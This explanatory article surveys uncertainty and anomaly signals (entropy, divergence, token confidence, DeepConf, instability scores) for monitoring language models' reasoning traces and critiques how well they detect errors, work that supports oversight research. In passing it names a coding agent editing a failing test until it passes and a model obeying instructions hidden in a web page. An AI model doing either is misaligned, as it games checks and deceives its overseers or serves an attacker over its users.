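# Uncertainty and anomaly signals for monitoring the reasoning of language models

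## What a reasoning trace is and what a monitor can measure in it

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Developers now train many of these models to write out intermediate work before they answer, such as restating the problem, trying an approach, checking a sum, or dropping the approach and starting again. This intermediate text is the reasoning trace. A trace may run to tens of thousands of tokens, far more than a person will read for every question. Researchers have therefore looked for numbers that a program can compute from traces and that change when the reasoning goes wrong. Some measure how unsure the model was while it wrote, and others measure how far a trace departs from traces that somebody has accepted as normal. A monitor is a program that computes such a number and raises an alarm when the number passes a set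 limit.

"Gone bad" can mean that the model's answer is wrong or that the model is doing something it should not, such as obeying instructions that an attacker hid in a web page. The model may misbehave in this way even when all its calculations are correct. Most published tests concern wrong answers, probably because maths problems come with answer keys and there is no equivalent for misconduct. A signal that detects wrong answers well may not help detect misconduct at all.

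A monitor measures only the text of a trace and has to infer how the model reached its answer, and the text is also weaker evidence of this than it looks. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, point out that the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models rewards a correct final answer whether or not the argument leading to it is valid. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, read the recent literature as showing that traces are often only weakly tied to the process that produces the answer.

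### How a model writes a trace

At each position the network computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The network outputs the next-token distribution, which gives the probability of every possible next token given the text so far. The program picks one token, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text.

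Suppose a trace has reached the words "To get the total, we" and the next word can only be "add" (probability 0.7), "multiply" (0.2) or "count" (0.1). Sampling means choosing one at random with those probabilities. About one run in ten continues with "count", and the rest of the trace depends on that word, so the same model can produce two quite different traces for the same question.

The $T$ in the formula is the temperature. At $T = 1$, the network's probabilities are unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the example probabilities to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. Many systems also apply top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold $p$.

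Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it involves no randomness. Grünefeld and colleagues generated all their traces this way. The model still computes a probability distribution for each token, and an "add" with probability 0.7 is just as uncertain when it is chosen automatically, so a monitor can still measure uncertainty in a greedily decoded trace.

Some studies score every token, while others score each step, which may be a sentence, a numbered stage or, for an agent, a single action. Steps are easier to interpret, but long traces often lack clear boundaries between them, as Gani and colleagues found when they tried to score steps one by one.

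### Entropy, surprisal and divergence

The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. In the example "add" has a surprisal of 0.36, "multiply" 1.61 and "count" 2.30. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural, and the bit when it has base 2. Entropy is the average surprisal, with each token weighted by its own probability:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i = 0.7(0.36) + 0.2(1.61) + 0.1(2.30) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

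Entropy is zero when one token is certain. With three possible tokens, its maximum is $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats, when all three are equally likely.

Entropy describes a position before a token is chosen, while surprisal describes the token that appears there. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, whose surprisal is never greater than the entropy at that position, so the average surprisal of a greedy trace can never exceed its average entropy. In the example, it picks "add" every time, with a surprisal of 0.36 nats at a position whose entropy is 0.80 nats. Entropy also depends on temperature. The same three-way choice has an entropy of 0.35 nats at a temperature of 0.5 and 1.02 nats at a temperature of 2, so two entropy figures are comparable only if they were computed at the same temperature.

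Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same tokens:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ is the average extra surprisal that a predictor $q$ incurs when the tokens follow $p$. Suppose a second model gives "add" 0.1, "multiply" 0.2 and "count" 0.7. It has the same entropy as the original model because it only swaps the probabilities of "add" and "count", but the KL divergence between the two is 1.17 nats. A monitor that measured only entropy could not distinguish the model that assigns the highest probability to "add" from the one that assigns it to "count".

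KL divergence generally depends on the order of its arguments. Between the original distribution $p$ and a uniform one, it is 0.30 nats in one direction and 0.32 in the other. Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is symmetric because it averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their mean, and it is at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The KL divergence of $p$ from uniform equals the maximum entropy minus the entropy of $p$ (1.10 − 0.80 = 0.30 here), so a score built that way measures confidence, even though its formula looks like a comparison with a reference.

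### What a monitor may have access to

All of these formulas assume that somebody can see the probabilities. Often nobody outside the developer can.

| What the monitor has | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| The text of the trace only | Length, comparison with other texts, surprisal according to a separate model that the monitor runs itself |
| Log-probabilities of the top few tokens | Surprisal according to the model that wrote the trace, approximate entropy |
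| Full logits | Exact entropy, exact divergence from a second model with the same vocabulary |
| Hidden states (the network's intermediate numbers) | Scores from a classifier trained on the model's internals |
| The right to sample again | Agreement between several traces, entropy over the meanings of their answers |

A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability, which is the negative of its surprisal. If a service returns log-probabilities for only the top few tokens, the monitor can calculate only a lower bound on the entropy. Suppose the list contains only "add", with probability 0.7, and "multiply", with probability 0.2. The remaining 0.1 could all belong to one token, which would make the entropy 0.80 nats, or be spread evenly over a thousand tokens, which would make it 1.49 nats. The lower bound is loosest at the positions where the model was least sure.

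Monitors also differ in how much they are allowed to resample. Anyone can send the same question twice, but the test of individual steps by Gani and colleagues requires the raw trace and permission to resume from the middle of it. They cut each trace just before a given step, had the model write ten new continuations from there, and counted how many were consistent with the original step.

Confidence estimates based on different kinds of access can rank models differently, so they are not simply better and worse readings of one quantity. Gani and colleagues estimated confidence on the same traces from hidden states combined with token probabilities, from token probabilities alone, and from resampling. Averaged over five datasets, the hidden-state method gave QwQ-32B a higher confidence score than a distilled 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (0.81 against 0.73), while the token-probability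 method gave it a lower one (0.69 against 0.77). The scales are partly arbitrary, since the token-probability score is divided by eight and clipped to fit between 0 and 1, but a change of units would not reverse the order.

### What the major providers expose

Developers cannot see the raw reasoning traces of the leading hosted models. OpenAI returns reasoning tokens only as opaque or encrypted items, though developers can request a summary, according to *Reasoning models*, an earlier edition of its guide. Google outputs only "thought summaries" for its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 omit even the summary unless the developer asks for it. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* lists the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full thinking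 and Claude 4 models as returning summaries.

A summary of the reasoning trace is a poor substitute for these purposes. Anthropic has a different model write it, so surprisal computed on the summary would reflect how that model writes. A monitor can still measure the amount of reasoning when the provider reports how many reasoning tokens a response used, as OpenAI and Google both do.

Log-probabilities have also become harder to get. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the log-probability, temperature and top-p parameters from any request that has reasoning switched on. Developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra, so they cannot get log-probabilities from Astra at all.

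Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform, covering the chosen token and its top alternatives. A short time later, a user, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that the newer models had stopped returning them while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that this is intended for all 3.X models. A one-line forum answer is weak documentation, but it matches what the user had observed on two of Google's platforms.

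A monitor can still sample repeatedly from any provider's model, but the provider decides which sampling settings take effect. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash* marks temperature and top-p as deprecated for Gemini 3 models, on the grounds that the model manages its own sampling. Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash still accepts these fields but ignores them, so setting the temperature to 1 may have no effect.

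Anyone who runs an open-weight model has access to everything listed in the table. Operators of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models can read the raw chain of thought, which the company's hosted models do not offer, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. Grünefeld and colleagues computed entropy over the full vocabulary at every token, using models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters that they could run themselves. A model's developer also has full access. OpenAI states that its systems monitor GPT-6 Astra for misalignment, so the company may be able to use signals that its customers cannot see.

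### Uncertainty, anomaly and error

Uncertainty means that the model spreads its probability over several continuations. An anomaly is a departure from a reference, which is the model or set of traces that defines what counts as normal. An error is a wrong answer or a wrong step. Researchers often measure the first or second in the hope of catching the third, and the words then start to blur. Each can occur without the others:

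- **Uncertainty alone.** A model about to name an unknown quantity hesitates evenly between "x" and "n". The entropy is high, either letter is right, and ordinary traces are full of such moments.
- **Anomaly alone.** A model trained and tested in English gets a question in Portuguese and solves it in Portuguese, correctly and with high probability on every token. Against a reference of English traces the text looks very strange.
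- **Error alone.** A bat and a ball cost 1.10 together, and the bat costs 1 more than the ball. A model answers that the ball costs 0.10, at once and with high confidence, in a trace that looks like thousands of others. The right answer is 0.05.

The last case is a confident error, which no measure of uncertainty will detect. Gani and colleagues' results suggest that confidence can stay fairly high even when most answers are wrong. Their 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 63% of a set of olympiad problems correctly, but only 6% of HLE, a set of expert questions from many fields. Its average confidence was between 0.73 and 0.91 on the olympiad problems and between 0.65 and 0.73 on HLE, depending on the method. These are averages over steps, and a trace can consist mostly of sound steps and still end in a wrong answer, so the mismatch is less serious than it first appears, but confidence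 still fell far less than accuracy.

Anomaly signals have a difficulty of their own, because whether a trace looks anomalous depends on the reference traces it is compared with. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a proposed framework for monitoring deployed AI systems, uses the word "surprise" for the gap between a system's predicted and observed behaviour. Surprise in that sense may be harmless, as with the Portuguese trace. Harmful behaviour can also be common in the reference. If a third of the reference traces show a coding agent editing a failing test until it passes, a new trace that does the same will look normal. An automatic grader will also mark it correct, because the test now passes.

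All of these scores are computed from probabilities, internal states or repeated samples, unlike the confidence that a model states in words, such as "I am fairly sure".

### Detection rate, false alarm rate and AUROC

A monitor flags a trace when the trace's score passes a threshold. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 sound traces and 100 faulty ones, and the monitor flags 50 of the sound traces and 60 of the faulty ones. Its false alarm rate, the share of sound traces it flags, is 5%. Its detection rate, the share of faulty traces it flags, is 60%. Statisticians also call the detection rate power. Loosening the threshold raises both rates.

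AUROC measures how well a score separates faulty traces from sound ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty trace has a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier on the shape of the uncertainty along each trace. For the small model Qwen 2.5, this method reached an AUROC of 0.807 on grade-school maths problems but only 0.519, close to chance, on a set of small logic puzzles.

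AUROC can mislead anyone running a monitor because it averages over all false alarm rates, including rates of 50% or more that no operator would accept. Two scores can both have an AUROC of 0.8 while one catches many faulty traces at a 1% false alarm rate and the other catches almost none. AUROC also depends on how the people who built the test defined "faulty". If it means "the final answer was wrong", as it does for Grünefeld and colleagues, an AUROC of 0.8 measures how well the score detects wrong answers, and the test-editing agent's trace would count as sound.

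## Token entropy and confidence along a single trace

A monitor with access to the model's token probabilities can compute the entropy at each token, which turns a trace of 5,000 tokens into a series of 5,000 entropies. Entropy is near zero in the middle of a word or a copied equation and rises where the model could continue in several ways. To raise an alarm, the monitor has to reduce the series to one number, and what that number measures depends on how the series is reduced.

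### Token confidence

Exact entropy requires the full distribution. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use a measure that requires only the $k$ likeliest tokens. If $P_i(j)$ is the probability of the $j$-th likeliest token at position $i$, the token confidence there is

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln P_i(j)$$

Token confidence averages the surprisals of all $k$ tokens with equal weight, whereas entropy weights each surprisal by the token's probability, so unlikely tokens barely affect it. When one token takes nearly all the probability, the others have very large surprisals, which raise the average. Token confidence is therefore high when one token dominates, even though a high surprisal normally goes with an unexpected token. With three possible tokens, equal probabilities give a confidence of 1.10, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1.42, and probabilities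 of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.08. The entropy falls from 1.10 to 0.80 to 0.11 nats over the same three cases.

Token confidence and entropy are closely related. If $k$ covers the entire vocabulary, token confidence equals $\ln k$ plus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's, and entropy equals $\ln k$ minus the KL divergence in the other direction.

Token entropy and token confidence can still rank positions in opposite orders. Take $k = 20$ and a position where two tokens have a probability of almost one half each, while the other 18 have one in a million each. The token confidence is 12.5. At another position, one token has a probability of 0.99 and the other 19 share the remaining 0.01 equally, which gives a confidence of only 7.2. Confidence is therefore higher at the first position, even though the top two tokens are almost equally likely there. Entropy correctly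 ranks the first position as more uncertain, with 0.69 nats against 0.09 for the second. Token confidence depends mostly on how little probability the unlikely candidates have, and a tie between the top two hardly affects it. Grünefeld and colleagues include a measure that does respond to such ties, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen token. It peaks when $p$ is one half.

### From a series to one score

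The simplest reduction is the mean over the whole trace, but it dilutes short drops in confidence. If confidence drops by 4 points for 500 tokens in the middle of a 20,000-token trace, the mean falls by only 0.1, too little to notice. The minimum over single tokens is too sensitive, because every trace contains a few harmless low-confidence positions, such as a choice between "x" and "n", and the minimum will fall on one of those.

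Fu and colleagues settle on something in between. At each position they average the token confidence over the last $w$ tokens, usually 2,048, and they score the trace by the lowest of these averages:

$$C_{\text{lowest}} = \min_{t}\ \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t} C_i$$

The 500-token drop now lowers the score by about 1. They also try the mean of the lowest tenth of the windows, which depends less on a single bad stretch. They try tail confidence, the mean over the last 2,048 tokens, because they observed that long traces often get worse towards the end.

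### DeepConf

Fu and colleagues built these scores into DeepConf, a method for making majority voting more accurate with less compute. Majority voting samples many traces for one question and returns the most common answer. It works well but takes a lot of compute. Raising Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems, took 511 extra traces per question.

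DeepConf has an offline and an online version. Offline, the program finishes all the traces, keeps the most confident 10% or 90%, and lets each remaining trace vote with a weight equal to its confidence. The online version works as follows:

1. The program writes 16 warm-up traces to the end and computes the lowest window average of each.
2. It sets a cut-off that only the most confident tenth of the warm-up traces reach (DeepConf-low) or that nine tenths of them reach (DeepConf-high).
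3. It starts further traces, updates the window average after every token, and stops any trace whose average drops below the cut-off.
4. The surviving traces cast weighted votes. Sampling ends when one answer holds 95% of the total weight or when the number of traces reaches 512.

The program can stop a trace early if the trace's score is the minimum over its windows, because once one window falls below the cut-off, later windows cannot raise the score. If the score were the mean, a trace with a low score halfway through could still recover, so the program would have to let it finish.

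The best-known result is the 99.9% that the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored on AIME 2025 with tail confidence and a 10% filter. Majority voting over the same 512 traces scored 97.0%, and a single trace scored 91.8%. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the gain over majority voting is about one problem. The 99.9% is from the offline version, which saves no tokens. The online version scored 97.9% on the same problems with 84.7% fewer tokens. Other gains were larger. On HMMT 2025, another 30-problem competition, tail confidence raised the score of a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters from 69.6% to 83.9%, or by about four problems.

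Across three models and four maths competitions, DeepConf-low saved between 44% and 85% of the tokens and DeepConf-high between 19% and 59%. Confidence accounts for only part of this saving. The majority-voting baseline always generated 512 traces, while DeepConf also stopped as soon as the votes agreed, which doesn't require log-probabilities. When Fu and colleagues turned off this stopping rule, the saving for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024 fell from 67% to 30%.

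The next table compares the reductions offline. Each figure is the average accuracy over 23 model-dataset pairs, with 512 traces per question and a filter that keeps the most confident 10% of them.

| Score used for the filter | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | 83.0% |
| Mean of the first 10% of tokens | 81.9% |
| Mean of the whole trace | 83.9% |
| Mean of the lowest tenth of windows | 84.0% |
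| Lowest 2,048-token window | 84.4% |
| Mean of the last 2,048 tokens | 84.5% |

The choice of reduction matters less than one would expect from the argument about dilution. The ordinary mean comes within 0.6 points of the best score in the table. Only scoring traces by their start lowers the result, which Fu and colleagues attribute to early tokens that mostly restate the problem and plan. Weighting by itself adds almost nothing, since the average stays at 83.0% when every trace votes, weighted by its mean confidence.

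The averages also hide some large losses. Filtering by mean confidence lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 92.9% to 80.3% on HMMT 2025 and Qwen3-8B's from 82.6% to 74.0% on AIME 2025. In such cases, the most confident traces agree on a wrong answer, and the filter removes the traces that would have outvoted them.

DeepConf's cut-off would make a poor alarm because the program derives it from traces of the same question, without any information about whether they are correct. Even on a question so easy that every trace is correct, DeepConf-low discards about nine in ten traces, so its false alarm rate on that question would be about 90%. This does no harm in a vote, where the program needs only a few good traces. A monitor that has only one trace per question needs a score that is comparable across questions, and DeepConf's results do not show that token confidence provides one.

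Later experiments with fewer traces found smaller effects. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, sampled 128 traces per question from a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. They tested 300 questions each from GSM8K (grade-school maths), MATH (competition maths) and the science and maths questions in the MMLU exam collection. Keeping the top 90% of traces by tail confidence changed accuracy by at most a third of a point, or one question per set. Keeping the top 10% lowered accuracy on all three sets, with a drop from 81.7% to 74.7% on MMLU. Liu and colleagues suspect the smaller number of traces is responsible, since a tenth of 128 leaves only about 13 traces to vote, compared with 51 for Fu and colleagues. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration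 of Truncated Decoding Trees*, used only eight traces from a model with 0.5 billion parameters. On GSM8K, they measured 33.4% accuracy for DeepConf and 31.6% for plain voting at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 raised plain voting to 41.3%.

### The shape of the series

A mean or a minimum discards the order of the values in a trace. Grünefeld and colleagues keep some of that order in an "uncertainty trace profile" with five features: the averages over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of the trace, the slope of a line fitted to the series, and how well that line fits. They compute these features for three measures of uncertainty: entropy, $p(1-p)$, and the sensitivity of the predicted probability to small changes in the model's parameters. They take each measure for both the next token and the final answer, which gives 30 features per trace. A logistic regression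 then uses these features to predict whether the final answer is right.

On GSM8K, the profiles reached AUROCs between 0.727 and 0.807 across five models, compared with 0.491 to 0.728 for the whole-trace mean of a confidence measure similar to DeepConf's. The improvement was greatest for Llama 3.1 (0.783 against 0.491) and absent for Qwen 3. A monitor could use a much simpler method, since next-token entropy alone gave 0.788 for Qwen 2.5, compared with 0.807 for the full profiles. On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, the profiles reached 0.799 for Llama 3.1 but no more than 0.672 for the other four models.

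Incorrect traces generally had higher uncertainty throughout, and their uncertainty declined less. How closely uncertainty followed a straight line was less consistent across models. The fit was better for correct traces in Llama 3.1, but better for incorrect traces in the models trained to reason. A monitor using this feature to detect errors would therefore have to flag poor fits in Llama 3.1 and good fits in the other models.

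Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, test how much of the trace a monitor needs to read. They take the mean and maximum of five token-level measures, including entropy and the gap between the top two probabilities, over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and compare the resulting predictions with those from the full trace. If a prefix predicts failure better than the full trace, they call the pattern committed failure, on the theory that the model has committed to a wrong path and later tokens only add noise. If the full trace predicts best, they call it persistent uncertainty. Of their 23 combinations of model and task, which range from Qwen3.5-2B on GSM8K to Gemini 2.5 Pro on competition maths, 14 showed committed failure and nine showed persistent uncertainty.

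Thoria and colleagues measure performance by PR-AUC, the area under a curve of precision (the share of flagged traces that really are faulty) against detection rate. Chance level on this measure equals the failure rate, so the figures can't be compared with AUROCs. In one of the clearest cases, Gemma4-31B on coding problems, the first 256 tokens gave 0.43 and the full trace 0.37. Pooled over the committed group, the best prefix beat the full trace by only 0.013, and choosing the best of six prefixes inflates even that gain. Thoria and colleagues also count the positive gain in all 14 committed combinations as a successful prediction, but they assigned a combination to that group only if its gain was positive, so this result was guaranteed. The two patterns may well exist, but the evidence that they are distinct kinds of failure is weak, and the practical benefit of reading less of the trace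 is mainly speed.

These studies disagree about where in a trace the signal appears. Fu and colleagues found no useful signal in the first tenth. Liu and colleagues slid a 64-token window along each trace and found that it separated correct from incorrect traces better the closer it was to the end. Grünefeld and colleagues, however, reached an AUROC of 0.801 on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens. Part of the conflict probably comes from what each team compares. Voting ranks traces of the same question, which tend to start alike. Grünefeld and colleagues have one trace per question, so their classifier can also succeed by recognising hard questions, which early hesitation may indicate well. This doesn't fully explain the conflict, because Liu and colleagues also calculated AUROC across different questions. Trace length may also contribute, since 300 tokens can be most of a short worked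 solution but only a small part of a long reasoning trace.

### Length as a rival explanation

Wrong traces tend to be longer than correct ones, so any score that changes with length will predict errors to some extent, even if it measures nothing about the quality of the reasoning. The minimum confidence across a trace's windows is especially sensitive to length, because a longer trace has more windows and its minimum will be lower on average by chance alone. For example, the minimum of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 2.5 for a hundred draws and 3.2 for a thousand.

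Averaging over 2,048 tokens does not remove this effect, because token confidence drifts slowly, staying high for long stretches and low for others, and a moving average preserves slow drifts. If confidence were independent from token to token, the average would have a standard deviation about 45 times smaller than a single token's (45 is roughly the square root of 2,048), and the lowest window of a long trace would hardly differ from that of a short one.

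Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested how much this matters. She sampled 16 traces for each of 200 MATH-500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems, using the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as Liu and colleagues. She computed a separate AUROC for each problem with both right and wrong answers, which removes differences in difficulty, and averaged the results over the problems. To remove the effect of length as well, she fitted a line that predicts the score from the logarithm of the trace's length, relative to the other traces of that problem, and computed the AUROC again on the residuals.

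| AUROC within a problem | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone (shorter is better) | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest 2,048-token window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Counting tokens did better than DeepConf's score on one dataset and about as well on the other. After controlling for length, DeepConf's score did no better than chance on either. The confidence intervals are wide on MATH-500 (0.37 to 0.61 for DeepConf's length-controlled score), where only 31 problems had both right and wrong answers.

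A second experiment shows that taking the minimum produces much of the dependence on length. Mallappa took single traces of at least 6,144 tokens and computed the lowest window score over the first 2,048 tokens, then over progressively longer portions. On MATH-500, the score fell by 0.74 as the portion grew to 6,144 tokens. When she shuffled the tokens, which keeps their values but destroys the slow drift, it fell by only 0.15. She also generated random series with the same mix of slow and fast variation, and in those the score fell by 1.10. These series contain no reasoning or mistakes, so drift alone can produce a fall of the size she observed.

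Incorrect traces vary slightly more from one token to the next, and a score based on this variation still had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both datasets after controlling for length. Combining the score with length did no better than length alone. A trained version that weights fast and slow variation separately had an AUROC of 0.60 on GSM8K under the same control, but only 0.51 on MATH-500.

Mallappa also looked at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which reasoning models use when they reconsider their work. Confidence drops sharply at such a word and recovers over about 50 tokens. The dip looks the same in correct and incorrect traces, though incorrect traces contain more of these words, 6.7 per thousand tokens against 5.8 on MATH-500. A dip therefore shows that the model is reconsidering, which is often the right thing to do. This gives reason to doubt that low confidence would reveal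 misconduct. A model that stops to question an attacker's planted instruction would probably produce a dip, but one that follows it without hesitation might not. All the studies in this section label a trace by its final answer, so none tests this.

In the audit's simulations of early termination on MATH-500, the simpler policy of sampling fewer traces and finishing them all reached 90.0% accuracy with half the full compute, while the best confidence-based stopping rule reached 88.4%. On GSM8K, the methods were within 0.6 points of one another.

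The audit does not refute DeepConf. Mallappa used one small model on fairly easy problems. On MATH-500, majority voting already scored 92.0%, and a better voting method could have reached at most 92.5%, the share of problems with a correct answer among their 16 traces. Her traces on that set averaged 3,761 tokens, and 44% of those that reached an answer were shorter than one window, so their lowest-window confidence was just their mean confidence. Fu and colleagues' token counts imply about 23,000 tokens per trace for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME 2024. Confidence may carry more information in traces of that length, although a minimum taken over more windows also tends to be lower.

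Correcting an uncertainty score for trace length can also remove useful signal. Getting stuck may make a model both less certain and more verbose, in which case its uncertainty is real evidence of trouble even though length predicts it. If the corrected score has an AUROC of 0.5, the original score may still predict errors, but it adds nothing to what length already predicts.

The other studies need the same comparison with trace length. Thoria and colleagues remove the text after the final answer, but this does not control for the length of the reasoning itself. Their fixed prefixes control for length better, because a prefix of 256 tokens is the same length whether it comes from a long trace or a short one. Grünefeld and colleagues do not compare their profiles with length, and their slope could be sensitive to it. If entropy falls from 1.0 to 0.5 nats over 200 tokens in one trace and over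 400 in another, the slope per token is twice as steep in the shorter one. Liu and colleagues also report no comparison with length.

Operators can measure a trace's length without log-probabilities, using the reasoning-token counts that some providers report. They may therefore get the most useful part of these confidence scores even when they cannot compute the scores themselves.

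## Shifts between one step and the next

In the earlier example, swapping the probabilities of "add" and "count" changes the distribution from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) but leaves the entropy at 0.80 nats. A monitor that tracks only entropy would therefore miss such a change within a trace. A sudden change might mean that the model has lost track of its reasoning, so several research groups have tried comparing the model's distribution at each step with its distribution at the previous one.

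### Jensen-Shannon divergence between neighbouring positions

The usual measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

In the example, $M$ is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The first KL term is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.39 + 0 − 0.14 = 0.25. The second term has the same value because $Q$ is $P$ in reverse order, so the divergence is 0.25 nats.

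If $P$ and $Q$ have no token in common, $M$ gives every token half the probability that $P$ or $Q$ gave it. Every logarithm in the formula is then ln 2, and the divergence takes its maximum value of 0.69 nats, however $P$ and $Q$ spread probability over their own tokens.

The divergence often reaches this maximum in ordinary text, because neighbouring positions usually call for different tokens. When a model copies "12 + 5" from the question, it puts nearly all its probability on "+" after "12" and nearly all on "5" after "+". The divergence between those two positions is about 0.69, even though there is almost no uncertainty at either.

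The measure is easier to interpret when both distributions are for the same position, because much of the divergence between successive tokens comes from the normal progress of the sentence. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses it to compare a model's next-token distributions for one question under two prompts, one that mentions the user's identity and one that is neutral, so any divergence comes from the prompt.

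### The instability signal

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, added entropy to the divergence to make an instability signal. Their unit is the single token:

$$I_t = \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde p_t, \tilde p_{t-1}) + H(\tilde p_t), \qquad S = \max_t I_t$$

Here $\tilde p_t$ is the distribution over the 50 most likely tokens, rescaled to sum to 1. A trace's score $S$ is the highest value the signal reaches. The main experiment used two small models on the first 300 problems of the GSM8K test set, with every trace stopped at 128 tokens.

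| Model | Decoding | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Greedy | 43.0% | 0.681 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Greedy | 12.3% | 0.657 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Temperature 0.3 | 12.3% | 0.667 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Temperature 0.7 | 9.4% | 0.741 |

The best figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.636 to 0.834, because the model got only about 28 problems right at that temperature. On the full test set of 1,319 problems, six models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters gave AUROCs between 0.643 and 0.714. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, the range was 0.568 to 0.675.

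The Llama model's accuracy in the table is suspiciously low, since the same model solved 43% of the full test set. The 128-token limit may have cut off many of its solutions before they reached an answer. If so, the score partly detected unfinished solutions.

A maximum also tends to rise with the length of the trace, so Chen and colleagues computed it over the first 50 tokens only. AUROC stayed at 0.665 for the greedy Llama traces but fell from 0.681 to 0.605 for Qwen. On the full test set, it fell from 0.692 to 0.598 for the largest Llama model. Some signal is therefore present early, but much of the advantage over chance came from later tokens or from length itself.

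### What the divergence contributes

Chen and colleagues also scored the greedy Llama traces with each part of the signal separately:

| Score, taken as a maximum over the trace | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Divergence plus entropy | 0.657 |
| Entropy alone | 0.650 |
| Change in entropy from the previous token | 0.563 |
| Divergence alone | 0.511 |

The divergence alone performs close to chance (about 0.52 in a second comparison in the paper). Chen and colleagues suggest that cutting the distributions to 50 tokens causes this, because two short lists may overlap very little. That probably contributes, but the divergence in the "12 + 5" example also saturates with the full vocabulary. Nearly every trace contains a pair of neighbouring positions with almost no tokens in common, so the peak divergence is almost always about 0.69 and cannot distinguish between traces.

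Entropy also dominates the sum. Its maximum over 50 tokens is ln 50, or 3.91 nats, compared with 0.69 for the divergence. At the peak of the signal, most of the likely tokens change in both correct and wrong traces. Of all the tokens in the top ten at the peak or just before it, 82% were in only one of the two lists in correct traces and 84% in wrong ones.

The most informative result comes from a control in which Chen and colleagues shuffled each trace's distributions before computing the signal. Shuffling removes any relation between one position and the next, so the divergence no longer measures a shift in the reasoning. The AUROC was still 0.652, almost the same as before. Their score mostly detects peak entropy, although they conclude that the signal needs both parts.

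Comparing a stretch of text with its neighbours may help locate an error. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) averages entropy over segments of a trace and reports a sharp rise in the segment where a failure begins. The average also stays higher in the invalid segments that follow.

### Early and late peaks

Chen and colleagues argue that the timing of the peak matters as well as its height. They took another 100 traces from the small Llama model, this time with full-vocabulary distributions, and sorted them by the position of the peak, once relative to the whole trace and once within the first 50 tokens.

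| Position of the peak | Whole trace: number of traces | Accuracy | First 50 tokens: number of traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 57 | 46% | 13 | 54% |
| Second quarter | 29 | 35% | 34 | 47% |
| Second half | 14 | 14% | 53 | 28% |

They interpret an early peak as "corrective" instability, from which the model still has time to recover, and a late peak as "destructive" instability. The second definition gives every trace the same window, which addresses the objection that late peaks leave no tokens for a recovery.

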